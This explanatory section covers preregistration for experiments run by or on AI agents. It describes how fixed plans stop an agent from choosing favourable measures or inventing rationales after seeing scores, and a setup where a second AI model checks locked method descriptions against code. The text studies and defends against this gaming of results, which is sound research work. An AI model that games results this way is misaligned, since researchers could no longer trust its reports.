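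### Plans fixed in advance

An agent can't choose the measure, test length or data exclusion rules that give the best result if researchers set them before the experiment starts. Experiments on AI agents need unusually detailed plans. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists choices that researchers could adjust after seeing results, including the model version, its randomness settings, the number of runs and how long each agent may work.

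A plan also makes wrong predictions visible. Askarbekuly and colleagues wrote down their hypotheses before the second study, so readers can see that they expected Codex's solution to transfer poorly to new recordings and that the result surprised them.

Chen and colleagues made their agents describe each method in a short paper before training. The system locked the description, and a second AI model checked that it matched the code. An agent therefore couldn't invent a new rationale after seeing the score. Agents could still try many methods, so the researchers still had to report the number.

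Registering a plan is less convincing when the experiment takes only minutes, because a researcher can run it many times and then register the version that worked. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes registering a plan for a model that doesn't exist yet. The researcher then can't test the experiment on that model before registering, but has to wait for the model, and a result that differs from those on earlier models may only mean that the new model behaves differently.

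A fixed plan could also prevent researchers from following up on something unexpected. Daley and colleagues avoid this by letting their agent look anywhere when searching for a fault, but they say that decisions to launch a product should rest on criteria set before the test. If the agent finds that a change seems to work only on weekends, the company can plan a new test to check.
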